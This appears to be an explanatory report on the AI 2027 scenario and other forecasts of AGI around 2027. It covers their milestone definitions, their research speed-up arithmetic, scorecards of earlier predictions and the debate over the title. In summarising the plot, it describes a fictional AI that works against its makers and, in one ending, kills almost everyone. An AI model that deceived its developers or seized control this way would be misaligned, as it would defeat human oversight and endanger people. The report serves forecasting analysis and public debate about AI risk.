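# AI 2027 and other forecasts of AGI by 2027: how they have been read, scored and revised

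## What the forecasts are and the terms used to judge them

AI 2027 is a forecast about artificial intelligence, written as a story. It opens in mid-2025 with unreliable AI assistants and reaches superintelligence in December 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it online on 3 April 2025. It is the best known of several detailed forecasts from 2021 to 2025 that predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do almost everything) in about 2027.

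Forecasters call a detailed story of one possible future a scenario. Even the likeliest scenario its authors can think of may be improbable, because each added detail could turn out to be wrong. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) call their scenario, *AI 2027*, a best guess and say they aimed for predictive accuracy. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Lifland recalls in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, that he wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined in mid-2024, Dean handled computing power and security, and Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them readable.

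Much of the early attention came from Kokotajlo's record. He had left OpenAI in a public dispute in 2024, and many readers thought a shorter forecast he wrote in 2021 had held up well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's launch post, presents the scenario as the sequel to that forecast. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, recommended it while noting that nobody has a crystal ball. Six weeks after publication, Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo at length for the New York Times in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Rodriguez and Cox of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours put the scenario's readership in the millions and say that the US vice-president, JD Vance, read it.

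In the AI 2027 scenario, AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, are clumsy but already useful to programmers in 2025. The leading company, a fictional one called OpenBrain, trains its systems mainly to help with AI research, and by early 2026 its algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI help. Better algorithms produce a better AI, which then does more of the work of building its successor. The speedup reaches 3 times in January 2027 and 4 times in March, when a system called Agent-3 takes over all coding. Agent-3 also builds training exercises to teach research judgement, which it lacks. The speedup is 25 times by August and about 50 times by September, when Agent-4 outperforms any human researcher, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year.

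AI 2027 places this chain in a political story, in which China steals one of the models and the US government works more closely with OpenBrain. The story splits into two endings when a committee must decide whether to keep using an AI that seems to be working against its makers. In one ending the company keeps racing and the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030, while in the other it slows down and narrowly keeps control.

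### The milestones

"AGI" is too vague a term to forecast a date for. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, explains in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) that it has largely dropped the term in favour of narrower milestones. The table lists the main ones, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Milestone | In plain words | The forecasters' test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC), in use since December 2025 | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | With 5% of the company's computing power, the AI alone gets as much coding done as the human coders alone would |
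| Superhuman Coder (SC), the milestone of April 2025 | An AI does the coding work of the company's best engineers, faster and more cheaply | With 5% of its computing power, the company can run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than its best engineer |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | The company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI | April 2025: the SC test, applied to all research work. December 2025: the AI codes as well as an AC and chooses research as well as a staff made up entirely of top researchers |
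| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | An AI could automate all white-collar work | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI could take over 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | An AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | The AI surpasses the best human by twice the margin by which the best human surpasses the median professional |

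The milestones don't have a strict order. An AC is easier to achieve than an SC because it only has to replace the human coders, while an SC must also be thirty times as numerous and thirty times as fast. The December 2025 definition of the SAR also dropped the thirtyfold requirement, so by definition an AI could qualify as a SAR before anyone has an SC. A SAR probably comes before a TED-AI, since a system could be very good at AI research and still be poor at some unrelated office work. The AI Futures Project describes its conversion from research skill to general skill as very rough.

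Dates for different milestones therefore cannot be compared directly, because the milestones may be years apart. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assume an SC arrives in March 2027 and estimate when superintelligence will follow. Their middle estimate is April 2028, but their 80% range runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. So one person can consistently expect superhuman coding in 2027 and superintelligence in the 2040s, and two people who both name 2030 may disagree widely if one means AC and the other ASI. Similarly, a forecaster whose date moves from 2030 to 2029 may not have changed their mind if the first date was for an SC and the second for an AC.

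### Time horizon, coding uplift and research speed-up

None of these milestones had arrived when the forecasters wrote, so they had to work from things that people can measure sooner.

Time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that an AI can complete at a stated success rate. The research organisation METR devised the measure. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) starts from METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. The model's 80% horizon was 15 minutes, meaning it completed about four in five tasks that take a skilled person that long. The model itself may have taken far less time, which the horizon does not measure. A horizon figure means little without its success rate, because the same model has a longer horizon at 50% success than at 80%.

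Turning a time horizon into a milestone is difficult because forecasters must decide how long a task an AI has to manage before it counts as a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's central estimate was a month and a half. Lifland's was ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. Both used the same graph, but a good part of any disagreement about dates can come from that one number.

Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. If an engineer finishes in one day what would have taken three days without AI, her uplift is 3. Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate uplift than time horizon because it is closer to what he wants to predict, but there was little good data on it when he wrote that in December 2025. Engineers' own estimates are not enough to measure uplift. The AI Futures Project cites Anthropic researchers who claimed that AI had more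 than doubled their productivity, but it also cites a METR study in which people systematically overestimated how much AI was helping them.

AI research speed-up is how many times faster AI progresses with AI help than without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this the progress multiplier. If a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5. They count only software progress, meaning better ways of turning computing power into capability. Computing power grows at its own rate, and they credit software and computing power with about half of past progress each. By simple addition, Agent-3's fourfold multiplier therefore makes overall progress 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 times as fast, though in the scenario they put it at "roughly" double. A quoted multiplier is ambiguous unless the writer says whether it refers to software progress or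 overall progress.

### Why a faster coder does not make research equally fast

In a hypothetical ten-week project, four weeks go on writing code and six on waiting for experiments to run, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. If the coder works three times faster, the four weeks shrink to one and a third, the other six stay the same, and the project takes seven and a third weeks. A coding uplift of 3 therefore gives a research speed-up of about 1.4. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would still take six weeks, a speed-up of 1.7.

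In a more cautious example, Lifland and Jurkovic suppose that AI agents somewhat better than those of early 2025 make many AI researchers 50% more productive. They guess that algorithms would then improve only about 15% faster, because experiments still need scarce computing power. If algorithms account for half of overall progress, that progress would be 7 or 8% faster.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that an SC makes the coding part of research about 100 times faster. They argue that research as a whole would then run several times faster because people would reorganise the work. A company could give all its computing power to its most promising team for a while (they guess a gain of 1.5 to 3 times), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), catch bugs before they waste a run (1.2 to 2) and test more things in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5). They subtract a little because identical AIs share the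 same blind spots. Multiplied together, the guesses come to 5.8, and they settle on 5. The scenario uses 4.

These multipliers are guesses, and the authors label them as such. They also report that the same factor-by-factor method gave a multiplier of 417 for the SAR. They thought that was too high and chose 25, based mostly on small surveys of researchers, one of them an informal poll of six people. The 5 therefore comes from a method whose result they did not trust for the next stage. It could still be right, but the speed of the scenario after March 2027 depends on multipliers like these, and nobody had measured one anywhere near that size.

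### Judging a forecast of this kind

Forecasters asked for a date may give their mode or their median. The mode is the single most likely date in their probability distribution. The median is the date by which they give the event a 50% chance of having happened. The year in AI 2027's title was its forecasters' mode, and their medians were later.

One way to judge the forecast is by its probabilities, but a single outcome can be weak evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives an SC a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gives it 2%. If no SC arrives, the first had given that outcome 75% and the second 98%, so the evidence favours the second by a factor of only 1.3. If one does arrive, the evidence favours the first by a factor of more than 12. Lifland's own April 2025 forecast for the SC had a median of 2030 and an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050, so almost no result this decade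 would be strong evidence against it. The story also did not come from the probability models. Lifland says on AXRP that the timeline and takeoff calculations came late in the project and served mainly to explain the authors' reasoning, since shifting the plot by a year would have required a lot of rewriting.

AI 2027 makes many intermediate predictions that readers can check long before anyone knows about superintelligence. For example, it predicts that agents will score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, in mid-2025, that AI company revenues will triple over 2025, and that algorithms will improve 1.5 times as fast by early 2026. Its predictions up to the end of 2026 largely extend trends that already existed, and it warns that its uncertainty grows substantially after that, when the feedback loop drives progress. Even a perfect score on the 2025 predictions could therefore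 show very little about September 2027.

Some misses also matter less than others. Lifland distinguishes the large claims, such as the direction of the technology and the involvement of governments, from details that the authors had to fill in with something. For the large claims, they tried to write down what they thought most likely. He recalls giving the particular goals that the AIs end up with perhaps a 10 or 20% chance. He also thinks the story may contain too few surprises. A story that follows the most likely course each month comes out too calm. If some wild event has a 3% chance each month, it probably won't happen in any single month, but the chance of at least one over thirty months is about 60%.

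The remaining test is whether the causal story holds, whatever the dates. It asks whether AI automates coding before the rest of research, whether automated coding speeds up research roughly four or five times, and whether AIs then acquire the judgement that good research needs, fast enough for each generation to shorten the wait for the next. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, an explainer from outside the project, takes this approach and identifies the key assumptions to watch. The causal story could be right even if events happen later than forecast, and a correct date wouldn't prove it. If AI were writing all of a leading company's code in March 2027 but the company's algorithms were improving only 1.5 times as fast as without AI, the coding forecast would be correct to the month, but there would be no reason to expect superintelligence by December.

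## Earlier forecasts of AGI by about 2027, and how they have fared

Other forecasts pointed to AGI by about 2027 before AI 2027 did. Kokotajlo sketched a path to it in 2021. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for it in June 2024, and in early 2025 Anthropic told the US government that something similar could arrive by then. Nobody can judge these three forecasts conclusively yet because 2027 is still ahead, but each also included shorter-term claims that people have been able to check.

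### "What 2026 looks like" (2021)

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) appeared fifteen months before ChatGPT. He wrote the most plausible account of 2022 he could, then did the same for each year through 2026, assuming his account of the earlier years was true. In his story, the chatbots of 2022 are fun but shallow, and the hype of 2023 far exceeds what most apps can do. By 2025, companies focus more on making models run longer before they answer than on making them bigger. In 2026, AI assistants finally do useful work. He also expected "bureaucracies" of AI components that call on one another and check one another's work, much like what programmers now call agent frameworks.

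Spicer, in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), identified 35 claims about 2022 to 2024. By his yearly counts, 19 were right, 9 were partly right or ambiguous, and 7 were wrong. Accuracy was lower for later years, falling from 7 of 9 right for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. He was most impressed by the forecasts that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations and that revenue in 2023 would be high enough to recover training costs within about a year. But he scored the claims alone in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and changed several scores after hearing from Lifland.

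Some claims are also vague enough that careful readers disagree about whether they came true. Spicer counted the prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the essay's best. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) described the same prediction to Kokotajlo as a miss, because companies did train some bigger models that year, and he agreed.

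Other misses are clearer. Kokotajlo predicted the chip battle for 2024, but as Astral Codex Ten notes, the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022. He expected AI to succeed at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2025, but that also happened in late 2022. His larger error about Diplomacy was to think companies would create agents by training language models on games. They trained them on mathematics, coding and web research instead.

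Kokotajlo's largest miss was his forecast of AI propaganda. He had expected automated persuasion to dominate political discussion online from 2024, and by 2026 to help split the internet into separate ideological territories, each with its own software. He told Collier that he "basically missed this", but said he was unsure how large the effect had been, since bot farm operators don't publish their results. That doubt is fair for covert persuasion, but not for the split of the internet, which everyone would have noticed.

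He was also too optimistic about chip factories. In the essay, many new ones ease the chip shortage in 2024, but Collier points out that nearly all of them were late and the shortage got worse. Spicer found him too cautious about AI's abilities, but more accurate on technical claims than on social ones. If AI 2027 is also less accurate on social claims, its chapters on governments and industry deserve less trust than its chapters on models.

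Thane (2025), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, found Kokotajlo's 2021 essay startling in hindsight and AI 2027 rather ordinary, and asked him whether well-informed people had found the earlier essay ordinary too. Kokotajlo recalled that acquaintances at Anthropic and OpenAI told him it seemed about right. That rests on his memory alone, but it fits how he describes his method, which was to watch the right things while few others did and then extrapolate simply. The essay was much less bold to insiders than to the public. The advantage of watching these trends should shrink as more people do so, and by 2025 a great many did.

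The essay does not reach AGI because Kokotajlo never finished the chapter on 2027, so its good score covers only the lead-up to AGI. Every claim that Spicer marked concerns a world in which people still do the research. In a note added after ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo said that his median in 2021 had been about 2029, but that the story as it developed led to an AI takeover in 2027. His first scenario, like AI 2027, therefore moved faster than his median forecast.

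### "Situational Awareness" (2024)

Aschenbrenner made his case by counting orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. In "From GPT-4 to AGI", the first chapter of his long essay *Situational Awareness*, he compares OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and its GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student. He then asks what produced that jump and whether the same causes would produce another by the end of 2027.

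He names three causes. The first is the computing power used in the largest training runs, which had grown by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year. The second is algorithmic efficiency. If a better method reaches the same result with a tenth of the computing power, he counts that as one more order of magnitude of "effective compute". He puts this trend at half an order of magnitude a year too, based on a decade of data from image recognition and less certain estimates for language models. He calls the third "unhobbling", which means removing obvious handicaps from a model that is already capable, for example by letting it reason step by step, giving it tools, or training it on human feedback.

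Four years at those rates give 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000. Aschenbrenner's figure is 100,000, which needs another factor of ten. Extra spending could supply it, since he thought a hundredfold increase in raw computing power very likely by the end of 2027 and a thousandfold increase plausible. The extra factor matters because his argument relies on repeating the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He estimated that GPT-4 used 3,000 to 10,000 times the raw computing power of GPT-2 and that better algorithms added a factor of 10 to 100, which makes the whole jump 30,000 to 1,000,000. A factor of 100,000 is within that range, but 10,000 is below it.

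Even then, the arithmetic only gives an amount of effective compute. To conclude that this is enough for "the work of an AI researcher/engineer", a reader has to accept the comparison with schoolchildren, which Aschenbrenner himself called flawed, and believe that unhobbling will turn chatbots into something like remote employees. He did not quantify unhobbling in his graph of effective compute. He also admitted that laboratories were running short of training text and that progress could stall unless they found a way round this, though he reported that people in the industry were confident they would. He concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", which is hard to score because it is not a probability.

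His nearer claims are easier to check, and several have done well:

- **Clusters.** He expected a training cluster costing tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2027. Stock Alarm (2026), a site for investors, credits him with forecasting clusters of about a million top-end 2024 chips, drawing one gigawatt, by 2026, and marks this as a hit. Its list mixes clusters that companies have announced with ones that already run, so "roughly on schedule" is a safer verdict.
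- **Investment.** In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* he wrote that many trillions of dollars would go into chips, data centres and power before the end of the decade. Galileo Research's *The Compute Arms Race* (2026), an investor memo, puts the 2026 capital spending of the four largest cloud companies at about $725 billion, up 77% in a year. If they merely held that level through 2029, they would spend $2.9 trillion in four years.
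- **Benchmarks.** GPQA is a set of doctoral-level science questions on which the best model scored about 60% when he wrote and specialists about 80%. He expected it to fall within a generation or two of models. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, reports a score of 94.3% by May 2026.
- **Electricity.** Dubach also credits him with seeing early that power would limit data centres more than chips. The wait for large gas turbines has since reached six years.

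The investment figure covers all spending by four companies, including spending unrelated to AI. It also reflects what those companies hope to earn. Aschenbrenner expected rapidly growing AI revenue to justify the construction, but spending alone doesn't show that customers are paying.

His political forecasts look weaker. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), whose author used AI to help write it, grades eight major predictions: three on track, two open, two too early to judge and one clearly wrong. The wrong prediction was that freely downloadable models would fall behind the leading models. This error weakens the geopolitical part of his argument, since a country has more trouble keeping a lead when capable models are free to copy.

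None of these checks tests the most important step in the argument. The overview of *Situational Awareness* argues that hundreds of millions of AGIs could make a decade's worth of algorithmic progress in a year or less. The accurate forecasts about chips and power concern the inputs to AI development. They don't show whether models will be able to do a researcher's job by the end of 2027, or how the pace of research would change if they could.

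### Anthropic's date

Anthropic published its forecast in March 2025, in its recommendations for the US government's AI action plan. It forecast "powerful AI", a term from an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who summarized the idea as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and could work by itself on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks. The company could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

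Anthropic expressed different levels of confidence in different documents. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which Ryan Greenblatt wrote for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in late 2025, compares the wordings. Anthropic's blog post said "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, while its formal submission said only that it "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Amodei's original essay said it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Greenblatt assumed for the sake of argument that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%. Amodei's own dates also varied. In one of the 2025 statements collected in Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, he called such systems quite likely within two to three years, which extends into 2028.

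Greenblatt then tried to make the definition testable. By his reading, powerful AI should be able, with almost no human help, to advance AI research at least as fast as people do, carry out the remote part of research at most scientific companies and laboratories, and do the great majority of remote office jobs. He would call the forecast clearly false if AIs obviously could do none of these by the start of July 2027. This is a high level of capability, somewhat above the SAR of AI 2027.

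To get predictions that could be tested before March 2027, he worked out what would have to happen in 2026 for powerful AI to arrive that month. He took the AI 2027 scenario, judged that the real world in October 2025 was about four months behind it, and compressed the remaining events into 60% of the time the scenario gave them.

| Date | Speed of research engineers with AI | What AIs can do inside the company |
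|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually complete engineering tasks that take a person a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Usually complete two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Usually complete tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Humans no longer needed | Do all research engineering, far faster than people |
| February 2027 | Humans no longer needed | Do all AI research |

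Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look roughly like the March row, and gave powerful AI by early 2027 a chance of about 6%. His main reason was METR's time-horizon trend, which at the time pointed to a horizon of 16 hours at 50% success by the end of 2026. He thought AIs would find real work inside a company harder than METR's tidy tasks, and would take a long time to gain the last few skills they lacked. He also thought that making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, and that powerful AI could still be one to four years away after AIs had taken over engineering entirely.

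The objection he took most seriously was that AIs could hardly do this kind of work eighteen months earlier, were now fairly good at it, and might be fully capable of it in another eighteen months. He granted that the METR trend was young and that people might have picked it out because it looked neat, so he allowed for the possibility of much faster progress.

In a related forecast, Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor marks this "false in the relevant sense", on the grounds that lines of code are the wrong measure. That is partly an objection to the question, but Greenblatt also thought the forecast had failed. He reports that in autumn 2025, when AI probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic kept, some Anthropic staff estimated that they worked only 20 to 40% faster, which explains the objection to counting lines.

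Anthropic's main forecast is still open in December 2026, though little time remains. On Greenblatt's compressed schedule, AIs should be taking over the last of the research engineering this month and the rest of AI research by February. He gave his 6% estimate a year ago, and said he would raise it to about 15% if AIs met the June checkpoint in full. By his reasoning, the early date would have remained unlikely even if 2026 had gone much as Anthropic hoped. The looser wording of the formal submission, "could emerge as soon as", is consistent with almost any outcome.

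### How far a good record should count

Collier told Kokotajlo that she found parts of AI 2027 implausible, but that the accuracy of his 2021 essay made her nervous about dismissing them. She asked how much weight she should give that accuracy. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he said. AI 2027 looks fewer years ahead, he explained, which makes it easier, but it has to predict more changes in technology. The 2021 essay followed AI from predicting text to writing it, then to reasoning in steps and acting as an agent. AI 2027 adds large groups of agents working together, models that keep learning after release, new designs and an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo had told Thane much the same in 2025, adding that it would be a huge achievement if AI 2027 looked as accurate in 2029 as the 2021 essay did in 2025.

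A forecaster's record is evidence of skill at the kinds of questions it covers. Kokotajlo has shown that he can predict what companies will do next with a technology they already have, but nothing he wrote in 2021 tested his judgement of how much automated coders would speed up research.

Kokotajlo says he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. Readers also heard of the 2021 essay largely because it turned out well, and they seldom look up the forecasts that didn't. Taylor reviewed predictions about 2025 and found that most had overestimated progress, though she notes that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect rapid progress. Kokotajlo answers that over the past decade the "sensible moderates" have done worse than the enthusiasts. Both can be right, since the moderates may have underestimated progress over the decade while the enthusiasts overestimated it for 2025.

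Collier and Kokotajlo disagree most deeply about their starting assumptions. Collier observed that at almost any time in history, people would have been right to bet against living through an industrial revolution. Kokotajlo replied that economic growth has itself sped up over the centuries, so the answer depends on which trend one extends. His successful forecasts about chatbots don't settle the disagreement, because people who reject the explosion can expect the same developments over the next few years. Matthew Barnett, one of the forecasters in Taylor's collection, predicted that AI 2027 would look roughly correct until around 2029 and that US economic growth would not pass 15% in any year up to then.

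## April 2025: why AI 2027 was set earlier than its authors' medians

The AI 2027 story was originally set at the median AGI forecast of its lead author, Kokotajlo. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland traces his own forecasts and Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018, about 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by that November. It reached 2027 in December 2022 and was still there when work on the first draft began in January 2024.

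At that point, Lifland was drafting a story set eleven years before his own median of 2038. He has explained that the scenario was supposed to represent Kokotajlo's view, because the team thought giving one person the final say would work better than designing by committee.

Kokotajlo's reasoning in early 2024 was fairly intuitive. Lifland recalls on AXRP that Kokotajlo thought AIs were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that companies mainly needed to train them for those. Kokotajlo also relied on what he calls a very crude version of the timeline model that Lifland and Jurkovic later built. Lifland is less sure which milestone the date referred to. He remembers 2027 as Kokotajlo's median for AGI but thinks the median for superintelligence may have been 2030. If so, the story's last step, superintelligence in December 2027, was earlier than Kokotajlo's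 median from the beginning.

The team had a full draft by December 2024 and spent the next few months revising it. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI to 2028. He said the main reason was the argument Lifland and Jurkovic were developing for their model. He suspected it convinced him partly because he had already seen gains from pretraining slow. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

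The authors considered moving the whole story back by a year. Kokotajlo says they decided against it because it would have meant extra work and wouldn't really have changed the implications. He says they would have rewritten the story if the modelling had convinced them that 2027 was implausible. In an Astral Codex Ten post subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", Alexander wrote that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because "it would be annoying to change".

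Lifland's median for AGI, by contrast, moved earlier, to 2035 in mid-2024, 2032 in December and 2031 by publication. Early versions of the timeline model produced earlier dates than he had expected, and AIs also did better than he expected on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. Work on the same model made Kokotajlo's date later, and the gap between the two men's dates shrank from eleven years to three.

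### What the authors believed at publication

| Author | Stated view in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Median of early 2028 for an SC and 2028 for AGI, with a chance of roughly 40% that AGI would arrive by the end of 2027 |
| Lifland | Median of 2030 for an SC and 2031 for AGI, with the scenario at about his 80th percentile for speed |
| Alexander, Larsen and Dean | Medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, according to Alexander, who gave no separate dates |

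By AGI, Lifland meant a TED-AI. An 80th percentile for speed means he gave events about a one-in-five chance of moving at least as fast as in the story. Alexander used the same figure to describe the scenario to his readers. Kokotajlo's 40% was about twice as high, but even he thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive after 2027.

In April 2025, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in the institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* that nobody associated with the project seemed to expect events to move as fast as the story. He made a possible exception for Jurkovic, who had worked on the timeline model but not the scenario. In the LessWrong discussion of the piece, Jurkovic apparently ruled himself out as an exception, giving a median for AGI in the second half of 2028.

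The authors had said in the scenario's first footnote that their medians for AGI were somewhat later than 2027. The footnote is attached to the sentence in which they call the story their best guess. Kokotajlo's median was one year later, and Lifland's was four years later. Kokotajlo also mentioned his later date in interviews, including his first about the scenario, with the journalist Kevin Roose. In their launch post on LessWrong, Kokotajlo and colleagues described themselves as "highly uncertain, of course".

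Anyone who read the footnote or the launch posts could have known that AI 2027 was set earlier than its authors' medians, but Harms thought the authors had put the point somewhere inconspicuous. He predicted that people would look back and call the scenario too fast, and he wished the authors had predicted that backlash more visibly. Lifland replied that a stronger signal might have been better, but that heavy caveats could have made the authors less credible to readers unused to such caveats. He thought footnote 1 was already "decently prominent".

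Lifland more readily admitted a problem with the main graph. He and Jurkovic had included their overall forecasts in a table, but the graph they circulated showed the output of a model, which gave an earlier date than Lifland himself believed. They hadn't had time to graph their overall forecasts, and he conceded that this was perhaps a mistake. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues repeated the point on the scenario's front page to prevent misunderstandings, which suggests that the footnote hadn't been enough.

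### Why the most likely year comes before the median

A forecast made in April 2025 could allow for AGI arriving decades later, but not before that date. Its probability curve therefore rises to a peak within a few years and then declines slowly. Each year after the peak is less likely than the peak year, but there are so many of them that the median falls well after the peak.

Harms attributed the long tail to events that could delay AGI, such as a war over Taiwan, harsh tariffs on chips or strict new laws. A hardware breakthrough could bring AGI forward, but by far less, because the wait was already short. He also pointed to two forecasting platforms, Metaculus and Manifold, whose graphs for AGI both peaked at about the end of 2027 and had medians in 2031. On that evidence, a four-year gap between mode and median was not unusual.

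A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose AGI is three stages away and their lengths are independent. Each length follows a lognormal distribution (its logarithm follows a bell curve) with a median of 12 months and a sigma, which measures the spread, of 0.8. About two-thirds of the time, such a stage takes between 5 and 27 months.

The most likely length of a lognormal stage is its median times e^(−σ²), which here is 12 × e^(−0.64), or about 6.3 months. A story that gives each of the three stages its most likely length therefore lasts about 19 months. The table compares that story with the distribution of the total, approximated by another lognormal with the same mean and variance.

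| | Months from the start | Chance that all three stages are over by then |
|---|---|---|
| Story built from each stage's most likely length | 19 | 5% |
| Most likely total (mode) | 33 | 30% |
| Median total | 44 | 50% |
| Mean total | 50 | 60% |

The step-by-step story ends 14 months before even the most likely total. Each of its three stages has only a 21% chance of finishing within 6.3 months, and the chance that all three do is about 1%. The other stages also can't make up for a slow one. A stage that takes 30 months adds almost 24 months to the story's timeline, while each of the others can save at most 6.3.

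Medians don't add up either. Three medians of 12 months sum to 36, but the median total is about 44. One commenter on *Thoughts on AI 2027* warned against the same mistake with forecasters' dates. If someone's median is 2029 for an SC and 2031 for AIs that outperform human experts, their median for the time between the two isn't necessarily two years.

Some readers thought the authors had made the error in this example. The authors say they wrote the first period, then the next, and so on until the ending, then scrapped the result and started again. If they had set their date by adding up the most likely next steps, it would have been too early even as a mode, and the footnote would have been wrong.

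Lifland replied that the mode applied only to the date, meaning the single most likely year for an SC to arrive, which for most of the authors was 2027 or 2028. For everything else, they also considered whether the whole course of events looked plausible, because always choosing the likeliest next step produces an overly calm story. For example, they expected some algorithmic breakthroughs before the SC, so they included the ones they thought likeliest, even though each might have had less than a 50% chance.

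The drafting history supports him on the date. The authors took the year from Kokotajlo's median before they worked out the months, so they can't have obtained it by adding up steps. Their forecasts for AGI also support him, if each follows a lognormal curve starting in April 2025. Lifland's forecast, with a median in mid-2031 and a 20% chance by the end of 2027, would then peak in late August 2027. Kokotajlo's, with a median in mid-2028 and a 40% chance by the end of 2027, would peak in May 2027. On that assumption, 2027 was the most likely year for both of them.

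Lifland's reply is less convincing about the smoothness of the story. Breakthroughs speed events up, whereas Harms complained that the story lacked events that slow them down. A commenter on Harms's essay argued that even the most likely three-year story should include some obstacle, since plans of that length usually run into one. Another commenter replied with an example in which there is an 80% chance of some obstacle, divided among eight possible ones at 10% each. The story with no obstacle then has a 20% chance, twice that of any other. This is a good defence of writing a smooth story, but in the example that story still has an 80% chance of being wrong.

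The objection also applies more strongly to the pace of events within 2027, when the story passes through several stages quickly. Even starting from a superhuman coder in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate put superintelligence four months later than the story does, a small difference given how uncertain they were.

### The argument over the title

One reader asked why someone whose median was about 2031 would write "AI 2027" and not "AI 2031". That figure was right for Lifland's median at publication but wrong for Kokotajlo's. Even after learning the real figures, the reader thought that choosing the most likely year was slightly disingenuous. He preferred a date from 2028 to 2030 because he thought that once 2027 had passed, many people would conclude that the authors were always wrong and miss the point of the story.

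Other critics had similar worries. One feared that by 2028 the public would take concern about AI no more seriously than it took the 2012 apocalypse in 2013. Another argued that most people treat a 10% chance of disaster as something that either will or won't happen, so putting a year in a scenario's name leads them to expect an outcome that is only possible. A critic whom the team had interviewed for advice early in the project thought the title would attract attention in 2025 but reduce credibility in 2027. He hadn't complained before publication because he didn't expect it to make a difference. Kokotajlo told him it probably would have, and he accepted that he might have made a mistake.

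Lifland defends the choice of 2027 with a rule of thumb that a scenario may use its authors' most likely date if they are open about it and the date falls between roughly their 15th and 85th percentiles. 2027 meets this standard because it is at Kokotajlo's 40th percentile and about Lifland's 20th. In the invented example, the most likely total of 33 months would also meet it, but the 19-month step-by-step story would not.

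The most likely year can pass the test and still summarize a forecast poorly. On the lognormal curve fitted to Lifland's figures, AGI has about a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, the same chance in 2028, and an 8 or 9% chance in each of 2026 and 2029. Because the curve is nearly flat at the top, a small change of opinion could move the peak by a year while leaving the forecast almost the same. Kokotajlo's curve has a clearer peak, with about 23% for 2027 and 19% for 2028. A title based on the most likely year therefore represents Kokotajlo's view better than Lifland's, as the team intended.

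The authors' other argument is that people should be prepared for AGI because, in the AI Futures Project's words, it "might be built soon". Preparing for 2027 leaves people four extra years if AGI arrives in 2031, whereas preparing for 2031 leaves them too late if it arrives in 2027. Lifland says he gave some weight to warning people that events could move very quickly, though he isn't sure this was decisive. He also says he didn't consciously choose the date to attract attention. When someone asked whether the team had really believed in so short a timeline or had wanted to frighten people, Kokotajlo answered that he had believed in it.

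This is a strong argument for publishing a story set in 2027 but a weaker one for the title, since the same story could have appeared under another name. Early warnings do harm if people stop listening after the date passes, and how much harm depends on what AI looks like by then. One reader who thought the authors' dates were too early told them not to worry about the title. He argued that if AI is advancing so fast at the end of 2027 that nobody still regards it as an ordinary technology, nobody will hold the year against them, and if it isn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped.

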